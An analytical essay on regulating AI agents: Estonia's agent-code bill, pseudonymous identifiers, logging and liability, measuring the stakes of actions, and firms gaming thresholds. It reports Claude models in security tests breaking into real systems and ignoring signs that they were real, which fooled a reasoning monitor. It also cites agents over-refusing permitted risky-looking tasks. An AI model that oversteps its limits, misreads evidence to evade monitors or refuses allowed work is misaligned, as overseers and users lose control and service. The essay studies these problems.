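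The government allowed 12 days for consultation on the draft, and practitioners, state bodies and lawyers all criticised it, according to the business newspaper Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments that called the proposal incomplete and contradictory and warned that it could be dangerous in its current form. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that did.

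Cybernetica's main security objection is that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, told Estonia's public broadcaster that an agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to a national ID card. Otherwise, people might give broad powers to an agent that is easier to hijack than their own login. This objection seems right, and it applies to any register of agents. Estonia's personal codes aren't secret, and Ilves points out that knowing someone's code is useless without their ID card and PINs. An agent code without similar protection would let a fraudster claim to be anyone's agent.

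Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that the cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November to amend the Public Information Act. The bill needs parliament's approval to become law.

Registration appears to be voluntary. Daily Baltic and Teige both say the bill lets people register a code, and Daily Baltic mentions no penalty for using an unregistered agent. Estonia therefore seems to be offering an identifier rather than imposing a universal minimum. The code could become compulsory in practice if banks and public services refused to deal with agents that lacked one. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a state project to work out how public services can verify an agent's authority and trace its actions. The project covers agents acting for businesses as well as individuals.

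Chan and colleagues suggest that visibility into business use may matter more than into personal use, so the Estonian bill is odd as a source of visibility. Its code would be available for the family's grocery agent but not for the firm's invoice agent or the operator with 500 agents. Starting with personal use makes more sense if the code is mainly a service to its users, who could delegate a narrow task instead of sharing a password. Starting with one agent per person also limits the damage if Ansper turns out to be right. But a successful trial with families would show little about whether the code can keep track of large commercial fleets.

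### Whether to spare personal use

One argument against putting duties on personal use is that a personal agent's records reveal a good deal about its user's life, and often something about other people who didn't choose to use the agent. An agent that arranges a birthday party might log a friend's new address, a child's allergy and an argument about whom to invite. Someone who stores such a log at home also has to protect it from burglars, malware and perhaps a hostile former partner.

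Complying is also harder for a private person who runs their own agent. If a company spends 50 hours setting up a logging system for 10,000 customers, that comes to 18 seconds per customer. A person who spends five hours setting up logging for their own agent bears all of it, and has no lawyer to ask whether the result complies. Many would probably ignore the rule, and a regulator could hardly inspect their laptops to find out.

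Compliance burden and privacy support different exemptions. The burden is a reason to exempt people who run their own agents, as the EU's AI Act largely does, but not a company that provides agents to families, because the company does the compliance work. Privacy is a reason to exempt both, and may be a stronger one for the company, which would hold records about thousands of households in one place. A rule that exempted families but required their provider to log everything would spare families the paperwork without solving most of the privacy problem.

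Supporters of a universal minimum can reply that personal use of agents can harm other people even when no company is involved. A man could use an agent on his home computer to send abusive messages to his former wife from dozens of new accounts. Another could have his agent book every table at a popular restaurant and sell the reservations. Personal use is also hard to define, since the second man might start by booking tables for friends.

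An exemption for personal use would make such people harder to find if it covered identifiers. It would matter less if it covered only logs, because the abuser is unlikely to keep an honest log and the restaurant has its own booking records. The case is therefore stronger for exempting private individuals from keeping logs while still requiring their agents to carry some identifier, which their software could add automatically.

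### Whether a pseudonym could satisfy both sides

A pseudonymous identifier is a code that stands for a user or an agent without revealing a name. Suppose the family's bank checks who they are and gives their agent a code with the bank's digital signature. The supermarket can check the signature to confirm that a real customer of the bank is behind the order, without learning which one. If the agent commits fraud, the supermarket can give the code to the police, who could get the name from the bank with a court order.

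The choice of code determines who can connect one purchase with another.

| Code that the agent shows | What shops could learn by comparing codes | Who could add up one operator's activity |
|---|---|---|
| "An AI agent is acting" | Nothing | Nobody |
| A different pseudonym for each shop | Nothing | The issuer, with the shops' records |
| The same pseudonym everywhere | Which purchases belong together | Anyone with the shops' records |
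| The user's name | Which purchases belong together, and whose they are | Anyone with the shops' records |

A different pseudonym for each shop looks like the best compromise. A pharmacy and a bookshop couldn't use the pseudonyms to build a joint profile of the family. If investigators asked, an issuer that had given 500 pseudonyms to one operator could still count them together, even though each shop might see only one.

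This gives the issuer a lot of power. If every shop contacts the bank to check a code, the bank learns which shops the agent uses. A signature that the shop can check by itself avoids this, but the issuer would still hold the list that connects codes with names, so a leak or a government demand could expose many users at once.

Pseudonyms also hide less when the agent buys something. The supermarket needs an address for the groceries and may see the name on the payment card. Pseudonyms hide more when the agent only browses, such as when it reads about a medical condition or compares insurance prices, although a bare mark may be enough there.

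Estonia's agent code would be only partly pseudonymous. Authorities could use the register to check whom an agent is acting for. A shop without access to the register would see only a number, but shops that compared their records could link purchases if the number stayed the same. Issuing a different code for each shop would prevent this, but it would lose the simplicity that makes a single personal code convenient.

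A pseudonymous identifier doesn't remove the burden of keeping a log, but users can limit how much data leaves their home. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* suggests putting hashes of agents' outputs on a blockchain. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. A family could keep its log on a laptop and publish only the hashes. In a dispute, an investigator could recalculate them to check that nobody had edited the log.

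Someone could guess a predictable record such as "groceries, 40 euros", calculate its hash and see whether it matches. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this. Hashes can't recover a log that the user deletes. They would show that a record once existed, and its absence might count against a suspect, but it could also be missing because the laptop broke.

Pseudonyms could therefore resolve much of the disagreement about identifying personal agents, but little of the disagreement about logs. The choice there is still between accepting missing evidence and asking families to keep records of their own lives.

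### Letting counterparties decide

The second alternative to tiers is to mandate nothing and let counterparties set their own conditions. A website might let any agent browse but require a signed identifier at checkout. A bank might ask for the name of the agent's user, while a weather service might ask for nothing. Each counterparty knows its own business better than a regulator does and can change its conditions in a day.

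A shop has a financial reason to refuse unidentified agents if their orders lose money on average. Suppose it earns 4 euros on a genuine 40-euro order and loses 40 euros on a fraudulent one. It makes money on unidentified agents as long as fewer than about 9% of their orders are fraudulent. A jeweller selling 4,000-euro watches at the same margin has the same break-even rate, but each fraud costs 100 times as much, so it has more reason to pay for a system that checks identifiers.

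Anthropic ended its February 2026 study of agent autonomy with recommendations that partly support this approach. It advised developers to monitor agents after release, train models to recognise when they are uncertain, and design products that let users see what an agent is doing and intervene. Anthropic thought it was too early to mandate particular forms of interaction, such as human approval of every action. It sells agents, so it has an interest in avoiding such mandates, but its data on how carelessly people approve actions provides some support for the advice.

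However, the recommendations are against prescribing how users supervise agents, not against requiring identifiers or logs to record what agents do. Monitoring agents after release even requires some way to connect their actions, which identifiers and logs could provide.

### Limits on the action itself

A counterparty can also limit what an agent may do instead of asking who it is. The family's bank could cap the grocery agent's spending at 100 euros a week, which would limit the family's losses if the agent malfunctioned, even if nobody kept a log. A log would only help people investigate the losses afterwards.

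A bank can also ask for fresh confirmation by contacting the user directly before it carries out an unusual request. In the case of the fraudster who emailed new bank details, the bank could have asked the firm's finance director to confirm the first payment to the new account. The message should go to her phone and name the account's owner, because an agent misled by the fraudster might otherwise pass on the wrong information or approve the payment itself.

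A smaller step would be for the counterparty to send the user a signed receipt after each transaction, listing what the agent requested and what it received. The user could check the receipt against what they had asked the agent to do. Because the records would be spread among the parties to each transaction, no single company would need a full history of what the agent does, though the user might accumulate one.

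Estonians already use similar limits with one another. Ilves describes company bank accounts where one employee can only view the balance, another can prepare payments, and only a board member can approve a payment above a certain amount. That last limit is also a threshold, so leaving requirements to counterparties doesn't abolish tiers and may produce thousands of different ones. An agent that shops at 50 websites might face 50 sets of conditions, which is inconvenient for a family and expensive for a small developer.

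Limits work best for harm that a counterparty can measure in advance. It is easy to cap spending but hard to cap the damage an agent could do with one email. A weekly cap on each account also doesn't stop an operator with 500 accounts at different banks from spending 500 times that amount each week.

### Rewarding records through liability

The law could encourage record-keeping without requiring it by reducing the liability of operators who keep good logs. Suppose the company that runs an agent must compensate its customer for any loss unless it can produce a log showing that neither the company nor the agent was at fault. Suppose also that a log clears the company in half of all cases.

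| Agent | Expected liability without a log | Expected liability with a log | Most the company should pay for the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery agent that wastes one 40-euro order in 100 | €0.40 per order | €0.20 per order | €0.20 per order |
| Invoice agent that loses one 20,000-euro payment in 10,000 | €2 per payment | €1 per payment | €1 per payment |
| 500 grocery agents, one order each | €200 per round | €100 per round | €100 per round |

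The most attractive feature of the liability approach is that record-keeping rises with expected harm even though no regulator has set a tier. The company has more reason to log the invoice agent's payments than a single grocery agent's orders, and an operator with 500 agents can justify a shared logging system that would be too expensive for one. The company still has to estimate the risk, but it bears the cost if it guesses too low.

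The incentive depends on people making claims. If only one customer in 50 claims for a wasted 40-euro order, a log saves the operator of the 500 agents 2 euros per round, which may not cover the cost of the system. Liability also has little effect on an operator that has no money or that nobody can find. A victim needs an identifier to know whom to sue, so liability works better alongside a universal identifier than as a substitute for one.

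Companies might also keep logs selectively or edit them after an accident. A court would need to know that a log was complete, and the hashes described above could help show this.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive creates a related incentive. It applies to products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose relevant evidence it holds, the court must presume that its product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This discourages companies from hiding logs, but it may also tempt them not to create any, since they can't disclose what they don't have. The directive partly addresses this by also letting courts presume a defect when a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove. It wouldn't help the firm that paid a fraudster, since it covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal data rather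 than purely financial losses.

### Agents that pass as people

A website can set conditions for agents only if it can detect them, and some agents look like ordinary browsers. When an agent also uses its owner's login, as in Ilves's tax example, the owner appears to be doing the task in person.

Stricter conditions can make this worse. If a shop blocks agents that identify themselves, or shows them higher prices, an honest operator loses business to one whose agents pass as people. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser agent shopped on Amazon while disguised as an ordinary browser. Most shops couldn't afford to detect such an agent and sue, as Amazon did.

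This problem affects limits on actions less than it affects identification requirements. A bank's spending cap applies whether a person or an agent makes the payment, and the bank can ask for fresh confirmation without knowing which. But if the user has given the agent their phone codes and PINs, the agent can confirm its own request.

A law could support counterparties by requiring every agent to carry a mark showing only that it is an agent, and by forbidding it to pose as a person. Shops and banks could then decide what else to require. The law wouldn't stop criminals, but it would remove the advantage that legitimate companies gain from disguising their agents. It might also need to limit how shops treat marked agents, or users would have good reason to remove the mark.

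### Harm to people outside the transaction

Counterparties protect their own interests, so they may accept risks that fall on others. In the earlier example, the shop accepted unidentified agents as long as fewer than about 9% of their orders were fraudulent. Suppose each fraud with a stolen card also costs the cardholder 20 euros in time and fees. Counting that loss, the orders do more harm than good once the fraud rate exceeds 6.25%. If the actual rate is 8%, the shop will still accept the orders, at the cardholders' expense.

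The gap can be much larger when the counterparty gains from the harm. If shops' pricing agents keep prices high, the shops and their suppliers have no reason to ask for records of how the agents did it. The customers who overpay may not know that agents set the prices.

Counterparties can also demand too much. A dominant shop could insist on the full name, address and purchase history of every agent's user, and a family with no convenient alternative would have to agree. Users could therefore lose more privacy when counterparties decide what to require than under a modest legal minimum, unless the law also limits what counterparties may ask for.

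Hiring has both problems. An employer that uses an agent to screen applicants decides what the agent records, and those records might be used against the employer. An applicant could in theory refuse to apply unless the employer keeps a log, but few job seekers are in a position to do that.

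## Whether stakes can be measured before an agent acts

A bank that caps an agent's spending and a regulator that sorts agents into risk tiers both have to judge, before an agent acts, how much harm it could do. Current methods can usually distinguish a very dangerous action from a trivial one. They are much less reliable for actions close to a threshold, and they can fail badly when the operator is wrong about the agent's situation.

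### The parts of an action's stakes

The stakes of an action depend on its severity, reach and reversibility. Severity is how badly the action could hurt each person it affects, reach is how many people that is, and reversibility is how much of the damage someone could undo. Multiplying the stakes by the likelihood of harm gives the expected harm. If all the harm is financial, then

expected harm = likelihood × loss per person × people affected × share of the loss that nobody can recover.

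Some invented figures show why all four matter.

| Action | Likelihood of error | Loss per person | People affected | Share lost for good | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a 20,000-euro invoice | 1 in 10,000 | €20,000 | 1 | 100% | €2 |
| The same, if the bank can usually recover half | 1 in 10,000 | €20,000 | 1 | 50% | €1 |
| Emailing customers a payment deadline, when a wrong date means a late fee | 1 in 1,000 | €10 | 5,000 | 20% | €10 |

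The email has the highest expected harm, even though sending it moves no money. A threshold on the size of payments would miss it.

Each part of the formula is harder to estimate than it looks. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a method for testing agents' awareness of risk, varies the severity of a scenario by changing what the action does, its scope, how vulnerable the target is, what else depends on it, who is overseeing the action and whether anyone can reverse it. A 10-euro late fee, for example, is a nuisance to most customers but a problem for one with an empty bank account.

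An action's reversibility can also change after the agent has acted. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, held workshops with 12 experts on what could go wrong when agents operate phone apps. They began with three simple categories of reversibility and found them inadequate. Some messaging apps let users retract a message for only a couple of minutes, and an order is easier to cancel before it ships. Even a cancelled action may leave a confirmation email in someone's inbox.

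Combining likelihood with severity requires a value judgement. A rubric in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) gives the same score to actions that will probably cause mild harm and actions that could cause severe harm. A regulator more worried about rare disasters would rank the second group as riskier.

### Four ways to estimate them

There is no standard measure of stakes. The five dimensions in Lassiter and Bent's survey of agent metrics include autonomy but not potential harm. A rule-maker could choose among four ways to estimate stakes.

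| Basis of the estimate | Example | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | The agent works in hiring | Before deployment | Treats trivial and serious tasks in a field alike |
| Tools and permissions | The agent can send payments | Before deployment | Shows what the agent could do, not what it is about to do |
| Features of the action | The payment is 20,000 euros and final | Just before the action | Someone has to write rules for every tool |
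| A score from an AI model | "Risk: 6 out of 10" | Just before the action | May be inconsistent, and false information can mislead the model |

The sector an agent works in is the crudest measure of the stakes, as the laws that list high-risk fields show. The agent's tools and permissions are more informative and fairly easy to check. An assessor could look for them in the agent's code, which Cihon and colleagues propose inspecting to measure autonomy.

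A list of permissions doesn't show the order in which an agent will use them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Either step may be harmless alone, but together they could leak confidential data. The paper proposes estimating, before each action, the probability that the action breaks a rule, given everything the agent has done so far. In one sample rule, the score for sending data outside the company rises with the sensitivity of what the agent has already read. If sensitivity runs from 0 to 4 and the agent has opened a level 3 file, any external email scores 0.75. The paper doesn't test this proposal.

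Rules about individual actions can be precise. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person writes down how to undo each tool's effects and how much would be lost by undoing them. Software then looks for a way to reverse the agent's next action and scores the action from 0 to 1. Suppose the person is 90% confident that a cancellation would undo a booking, and the fee counts as a 20% loss. The booking scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the system refuses it because the minimum is 0.80. If several steps are involved, the score is that of the least reversible one.

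In tests on simulated customer service, this check improved the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and industry. It helped four of the six models with airline bookings but made five of the six worse at retail tasks. The scores measure how well agents completed their tasks, not how much harm the check prevented. The results are less discouraging for record-keeping than for blocking, because an overcautious check that only triggers a fuller log doesn't stop a customer from getting a refund.

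### A scheme with five classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by reversibility. The scheme is meant for deciding when an agent needs permission, but a regulator could attach logging requirements to the same classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Checking whether milk is in stock | Act alone |
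| R1 | Someone can restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a private file with a saved copy | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | A further step can put things right at a known cost | Placing an order with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can access an account | Ask every time |
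| R4 | Irreversible | Sending a confidential document to an outsider | Never act alone |

The software looks up each tool in a register and then checks the details of the request, because the same tool can do harmless or harmful things. If an action has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. Any action the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. The register covers 536 tools, of which 62.1% are in R0 and 21.5% are in R4.

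Waghmare and Sufi's experiments show that the effects of an action depend on the circumstances. They typed text into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three, so no single class for "close a tab" would always be right. In another test, restoring a file to its state before the agent's edit also erased work that a colleague had added later.

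People may also disagree about the classes. Sufi classified 148 tools from a sample of the register, matching the existing class for 75 of them (50.7%) and choosing a higher class for 67 and a lower one for six. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change before it was undone. Sufi helped write the paper and mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested, so this was not an independent check. Still, it suggests that written definitions alone won't make two assessors put a tool in the same tier.

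The scheme offers some support for looking at sequences of actions. One version of the software rates any action that could send data out as R4 once the agent has read something, unless the recipient is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi applied this version to recordings of earlier agent runs. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could analyse, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only separates reading from writing. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. But all 11 extra catches depended on treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data, and the recordings came from a single AI model.

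*Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a similar scheme with four classes, and points out that only changes to the tools or workflow, such as adding a way to cancel, can make an irreversible action reversible; a better AI model can't. A regulator could therefore encourage lower stakes as well as measure them, by putting payments that the bank holds for a day in a lighter tier than instant ones.

### Claude's scores for real tool calls

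In a February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude rate a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, scoring each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant the action could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

Most of the calls were low-risk. Claude classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval, and 73% as having some human involvement. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. In Waghmare and Sufi's register, 21.5% of tools are irreversible, but the two figures are compatible because agents use some tools much more than others. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a coding agent may edit files many times for every email it sends.

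These figures cover only one company's models. Anthropic couldn't link separate calls into sessions, so it would have seen a database search and an external email as two unrelated events. It also couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation, and it believes that many of the riskiest calls were security tests. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. The published clusters also leave out tasks that only a few customers perform, which could include some of the most dangerous.

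Such scores might work as thresholds. For example, one simple rule would require a full log if a cluster's average risk is at least 4, and another would require one if its average autonomy is at least 7. The table applies both rules to the ten clusters that Anthropic gives as examples of high risk or high autonomy.

| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy | Risk of 4 or more | Autonomy of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
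| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 | Yes | No |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 | Yes | No |
| Responding to fire emergencies | 3.6 | 5.2 | No | No |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 | No | No |
| Testing security by stealing credentials | 3.3 | 8.3 | No | Yes |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 | No | Yes |
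| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 | No | Yes |
| Watching email for urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 | No | Yes |
| Checking that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 | No | Yes |

The risk rule misses automated cryptocurrency trading, and the autonomy rule misses the retrieval of patient records. Requiring a full log if either score is high covers both, but it also covers meeting reminders. Requiring a full log only if both scores are high covers just the case of the stolen access keys, which may well have been a test. Anthropic chose these clusters because they were extreme, so the table doesn't show what share of all activity each rule would cover.

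The risk score for cryptocurrency trading is surprisingly low, possibly because many of the trades were simulated. If 85% were simulated trades with a score of 1 and 15% were real trades with a score of 9, the average would be exactly 2.2. A rule that scored each trade separately would flag the real ones, but only if the model could distinguish them from simulated ones.

Reversibility alone isn't enough to measure an action's stakes. Looking up a patient record inside a hospital changes nothing, so it would probably be R0 under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme. But Claude rated it among the riskiest things agents do, presumably because of what the records contain.

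A fixed threshold such as 4 is also hard to justify. Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements, and another model might give the same action a 3 or a 5. If a regulator instead targeted the riskiest 5% of actions, the tier for a family's grocery order would depend partly on what everyone else's agents were doing.

### False alarms when serious actions are rare

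If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, even an accurate classifier can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose agents take a million actions, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the irreversible ones and 95% of the rest. It would flag 7,600 of the 8,000 irreversible actions, but it would also wrongly flag 49,600 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 irreversible actions | 7,600 | 400 |
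| 992,000 other actions | 49,600 | 942,400 |

About 13% of the flagged actions are irreversible. If a person had to spend ten seconds approving each flagged action, that would take about 159 hours, most of it on actions that didn't need approval. People would probably start approving actions without looking at them.

A false alarm matters less if it only triggers a fuller log, but many false alarms can still outweigh the benefit of correct flags. In the earlier model of logging costs, replacing a light log with a full one gained 16 when the expected harm was 50 and lost 6.5 when it was 5. If irreversible actions have an expected harm of 50 and all others 5, the classifier's correct flags gain 121,600 and its false alarms lose 322,400, so it would be better to keep light logs for every action. The classifier would be worth using only if irreversible actions had an expected harm above about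 103, or if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 1.9% of the other actions.

A simple check before the classifier runs can change this result. Suppose 900,000 of the million actions use tools that can't do anything irreversible, and the classifier looks only at the other 100,000. It still catches 7,600 irreversible actions, but false alarms fall to 4,600, and the net gain is 91,700. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, similarly needs to send only a small share of its agent's actions to a classifier, because lists of permitted commands and isolated environments cover many of the others.

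Anthropic's study also suggests that a 5% false-alarm rate is too pessimistic. If Claude had wrongly labelled 5% of reversible actions as irreversible, it would have reported at least 5% of actions as irreversible, not 0.8%. Its false-alarm rate on that sample must therefore have been below about 1%. The 0.8% figure doesn't show how many irreversible actions Claude missed. If it caught only half of them, their true share could be as high as 1.6%.

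### When the agent's situation isn't what its operator says

All four kinds of estimate depend on information about what an agent is doing and where, and that information can be wrong. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models taking cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet.

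An attack on a simulated company has almost no stakes, but the same commands can seriously damage a real one. A regulator who accepted the operator's description would have put these agents in the lightest tier. That description was wrong, even though Anthropic believed it. Checking directly whether the agents could reach the internet would have been more reliable.

The agent's own account can be misleading too. Anthropic reported in July that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise, but by September it had concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. When Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents, it found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Newer monitors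 that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from whatever scores its actions may therefore help. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the same model the results of individual tool calls without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. But a scorer that sees only one step can't detect a leak that takes two steps. A reasonable compromise would be to show the scorer every action and result but not the agent's explanations.

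Context can also make an action look more dangerous than it is. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) varied how risky the same tasks looked and whether the agent had permission to do them. GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5% of the tasks that looked routine but weren't allowed, but it completed only 28.7% of those that looked risky and were allowed. They also note that the facts that decide whether an action is acceptable may emerge only while the agent is working. A tier assigned at the start should therefore be able to change, for example when an agent that was supposed to be offline gets a reply from an outside server.

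Anthropic used stored records to determine the extent of the problem. After discovering the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic could not have made this search if a rule had exempted simulations from logging. This is a strong reason to require companies to keep records even of work they consider harmless, but a weaker reason to require the same of families, whose logs are far more private.

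### How well models' ratings match people's

Models and people agree fairly well about which of two very different dangers is worse. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety test for robots and other agents that act in physical settings, had two AI models rate hazards from 1 to 10. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. People agreed with the resulting order in 93.3% of 30 pairs, but no pair contained two hazards from the same severity level.

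*AgentBoundary* reports that human and automatic scores for the risk of an agent's tool calls were within one point of each other in 96.7% of comparisons. The scale has only four points, so even two raters choosing at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time. A one-point difference can also change the verdict, since a score of 2 passes and a score of 1 fails.

Human raters often disagree when they must label an agent's run either safe or unsafe. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of human raters gave the same verdict on 80.0% of 160 runs, and the AI judge agreed with individual raters almost as often (78.1%). *AgentAuditor* (2025) found that its AI judge was about as accurate as an average human rater on three sets of tests. These results suggest that replacing the AI judge with one person wouldn't make verdicts on borderline cases much more reliable.

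Models can err in either direction when they estimate stakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the models they tested, which are now old, tended to overestimate the impact of actions in phone apps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that models' probability estimates were within 6% of experts' on average, but that their estimates of total risk may have been too low. A regulator therefore couldn't correct the scores by raising or lowering them all.

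The same model can also give different results for identical cases. Cursor ran its classifier repeatedly on the same cases to find any with split results, such as an action allowed six times and blocked four times. Split results usually meant that the classifier's instructions were too vague, and Cursor could then clarify them. If a legal requirement depended on a model's score, two identical payments could be subject to different duties. Averaging several scores would help, but it would make each decision slower and more expensive.

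Agreement between models and people also doesn't show that either is right. None of these comparisons checked whether the highest-scoring actions caused the most harm. The raters in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* and *AgentBoundary* also judged what an agent had already done, which is easier than predicting what it is about to do.

### A study that could settle the question

A better study would follow real actions from before they happen until their consequences are known. Researchers would recruit organisations that use agents from several providers and will share their records. Just before each action, the researchers would record all four kinds of estimate, using only the information available at the time. They would then track refunds, complaints, corrections and losses for perhaps a year to see which kind of estimate had best identified the harmful actions.

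Several people should also rate each action, without seeing one another's ratings or the model's. Waghmare and Sufi recommend agreeing beforehand on which effects count, giving raters enough evidence and collecting their ratings before any discussion. These steps would show how much of the disagreement comes from unclear definitions. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* outlines a smaller test that had not yet been run. It would compare the approval tier its software chooses with correct answers prepared in advance.

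The study would have to be large. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 80 of them. A classifier that missed four would have an apparent miss rate of 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. Estimating it to within two percentage points would take around 460 irreversible actions, or a random sample of about 57,000 actions. Researchers could use a smaller sample if they deliberately included more actions that send, pay or delete something.

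Even that wouldn't reveal much about the worst outcomes, because 57,000 ordinary actions might not include a disaster. The study could show whether a model's score predicts fraud and mistaken orders better than a simple list of tools does. For an agent with access to dangerous pathogens, a regulator would still have to rely mainly on what the agent can do.

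## How an operator could stay below a threshold

An operator just above any threshold gains by shrinking or splitting its activity whenever that costs less than complying with the duty that begins there. Splitting is the bigger problem for visibility requirements, because the total activity stays the same but is no longer recorded.

### What splitting saves

Suppose operators must keep a record of every payment of 1,000 euros or more, and each record costs 5 euros. If an agent makes one payment of 1,200 euros, its operator must keep a record, but not if the agent splits it into two payments of 600 euros. Splitting the payment therefore saves the operator 5 euros, minus the cost of making the second payment.

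If a clerk who earns 30 euros an hour needs ten minutes to enter and check the second payment, that work costs 5 euros and the firm gains nothing by splitting the payment. If software does the same work for 5 cents, the firm saves 4.95 euros. The lower cost also makes it worthwhile to split much larger payments, which need more parts.

| Cost of each extra payment | Payments worth splitting |
|---|---|
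| €5 | None |
| €2 | Up to about €3,000 |
| €0.25 | Up to about €20,000 |
| €0.05 | Up to about €100,000 |

At 5 cents per payment, splitting a 20,000-euro invoice into 21 payments would cost the firm an extra 1 euro but still save it 4 euros overall. A manager would be unlikely to do this by hand for so little, but software could do it for every invoice. If one of these split invoices turned out to be fraudulent, investigators would have no detailed record of a 20,000-euro loss.

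Shrinking an order is worthwhile over a much narrower range. A firm that earns 10% on the goods it buys could cut a 1,040-euro order to 999 euros, losing about 4 euros of profit to save the 5 euros that keeping the record would cost. Above about 1,050 euros, the firm would do better to place the full order and keep the record.

These calculations apply to an operator who cares only about the cost of the record. A fraudster would pay far more than 5 euros to avoid leaving a record, so making records cheaper would mainly discourage splitting by honest firms.

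### Why so many French firms had 49 employees

French labour law provides a well-studied example of how firms respond to a threshold. A firm that reaches 50 employees must, among other things, set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff), form a health and safety committee and share profits with its workers. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied the threshold's effect using tax data from 1995 to 2007 on about 200,000 manufacturing firms a year.

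The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. In the French data it spiked at 49 employees, dropped sharply at 50 and stayed lower than expected among larger firms. Firms also tended to stay at 49. About 12% had exactly that many employees two years running, compared with 4% at 47. From these patterns, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

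Later work suggests that many of these firms had reached the threshold but under-reported their workforce. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated firms' sizes from the payroll records of individual employees, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms under-reporting their workforce jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees often left out one, those with 51 left out two, and so on.

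Compliance also followed declared size. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when declared size passed 49, but barely changed when actual size passed 49. Firms that under-reported their size seemed to grow as fast as other firms.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, explain how firms got away with this. The labour code had complicated rules for counting staff, and employers didn't have to declare the result. Workers and unions couldn't see the contracts needed to calculate it, so in practice they could rely only on the simpler headcount in a firm's published accounts. Firms faced no real penalty for misreporting that headcount.

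Garicano and colleagues considered misreporting but doubted that it explained much, because workers are hard to hide and France had 2,190 inspectors. Their cost estimate was also similar when they used payroll data, because it depends mainly on the shortage of larger firms rather than on the spike. Even so, the payroll evidence is more convincing about the spike. It also makes the cost estimate look too high, because a firm that never set up a works council didn't bear the cost of one.

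The later finding is more worrying for AI agents. If firms can understate something as visible as the size of their staff, operators could easily understate how many agents they run or what those agents do.

Firms have avoided other thresholds by splitting into smaller companies. When Japan introduced a value-added tax (VAT) in 1989, companies with annual sales below 500 million yen could use a simplified calculation that often reduced their bill. Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, estimated that the tax influenced the founding of 11% to 13% of the new companies that Japanese corporate groups set up between July 1988 and March 1991. Much of this splitting happened within 18 months of the law taking effect. Some groups split for a benefit of $10,000 to $25,000 a year, even though a new company needs its own registration and administration. Opening another account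 or starting another agent is much easier, so operators might split their activity for far smaller gains.

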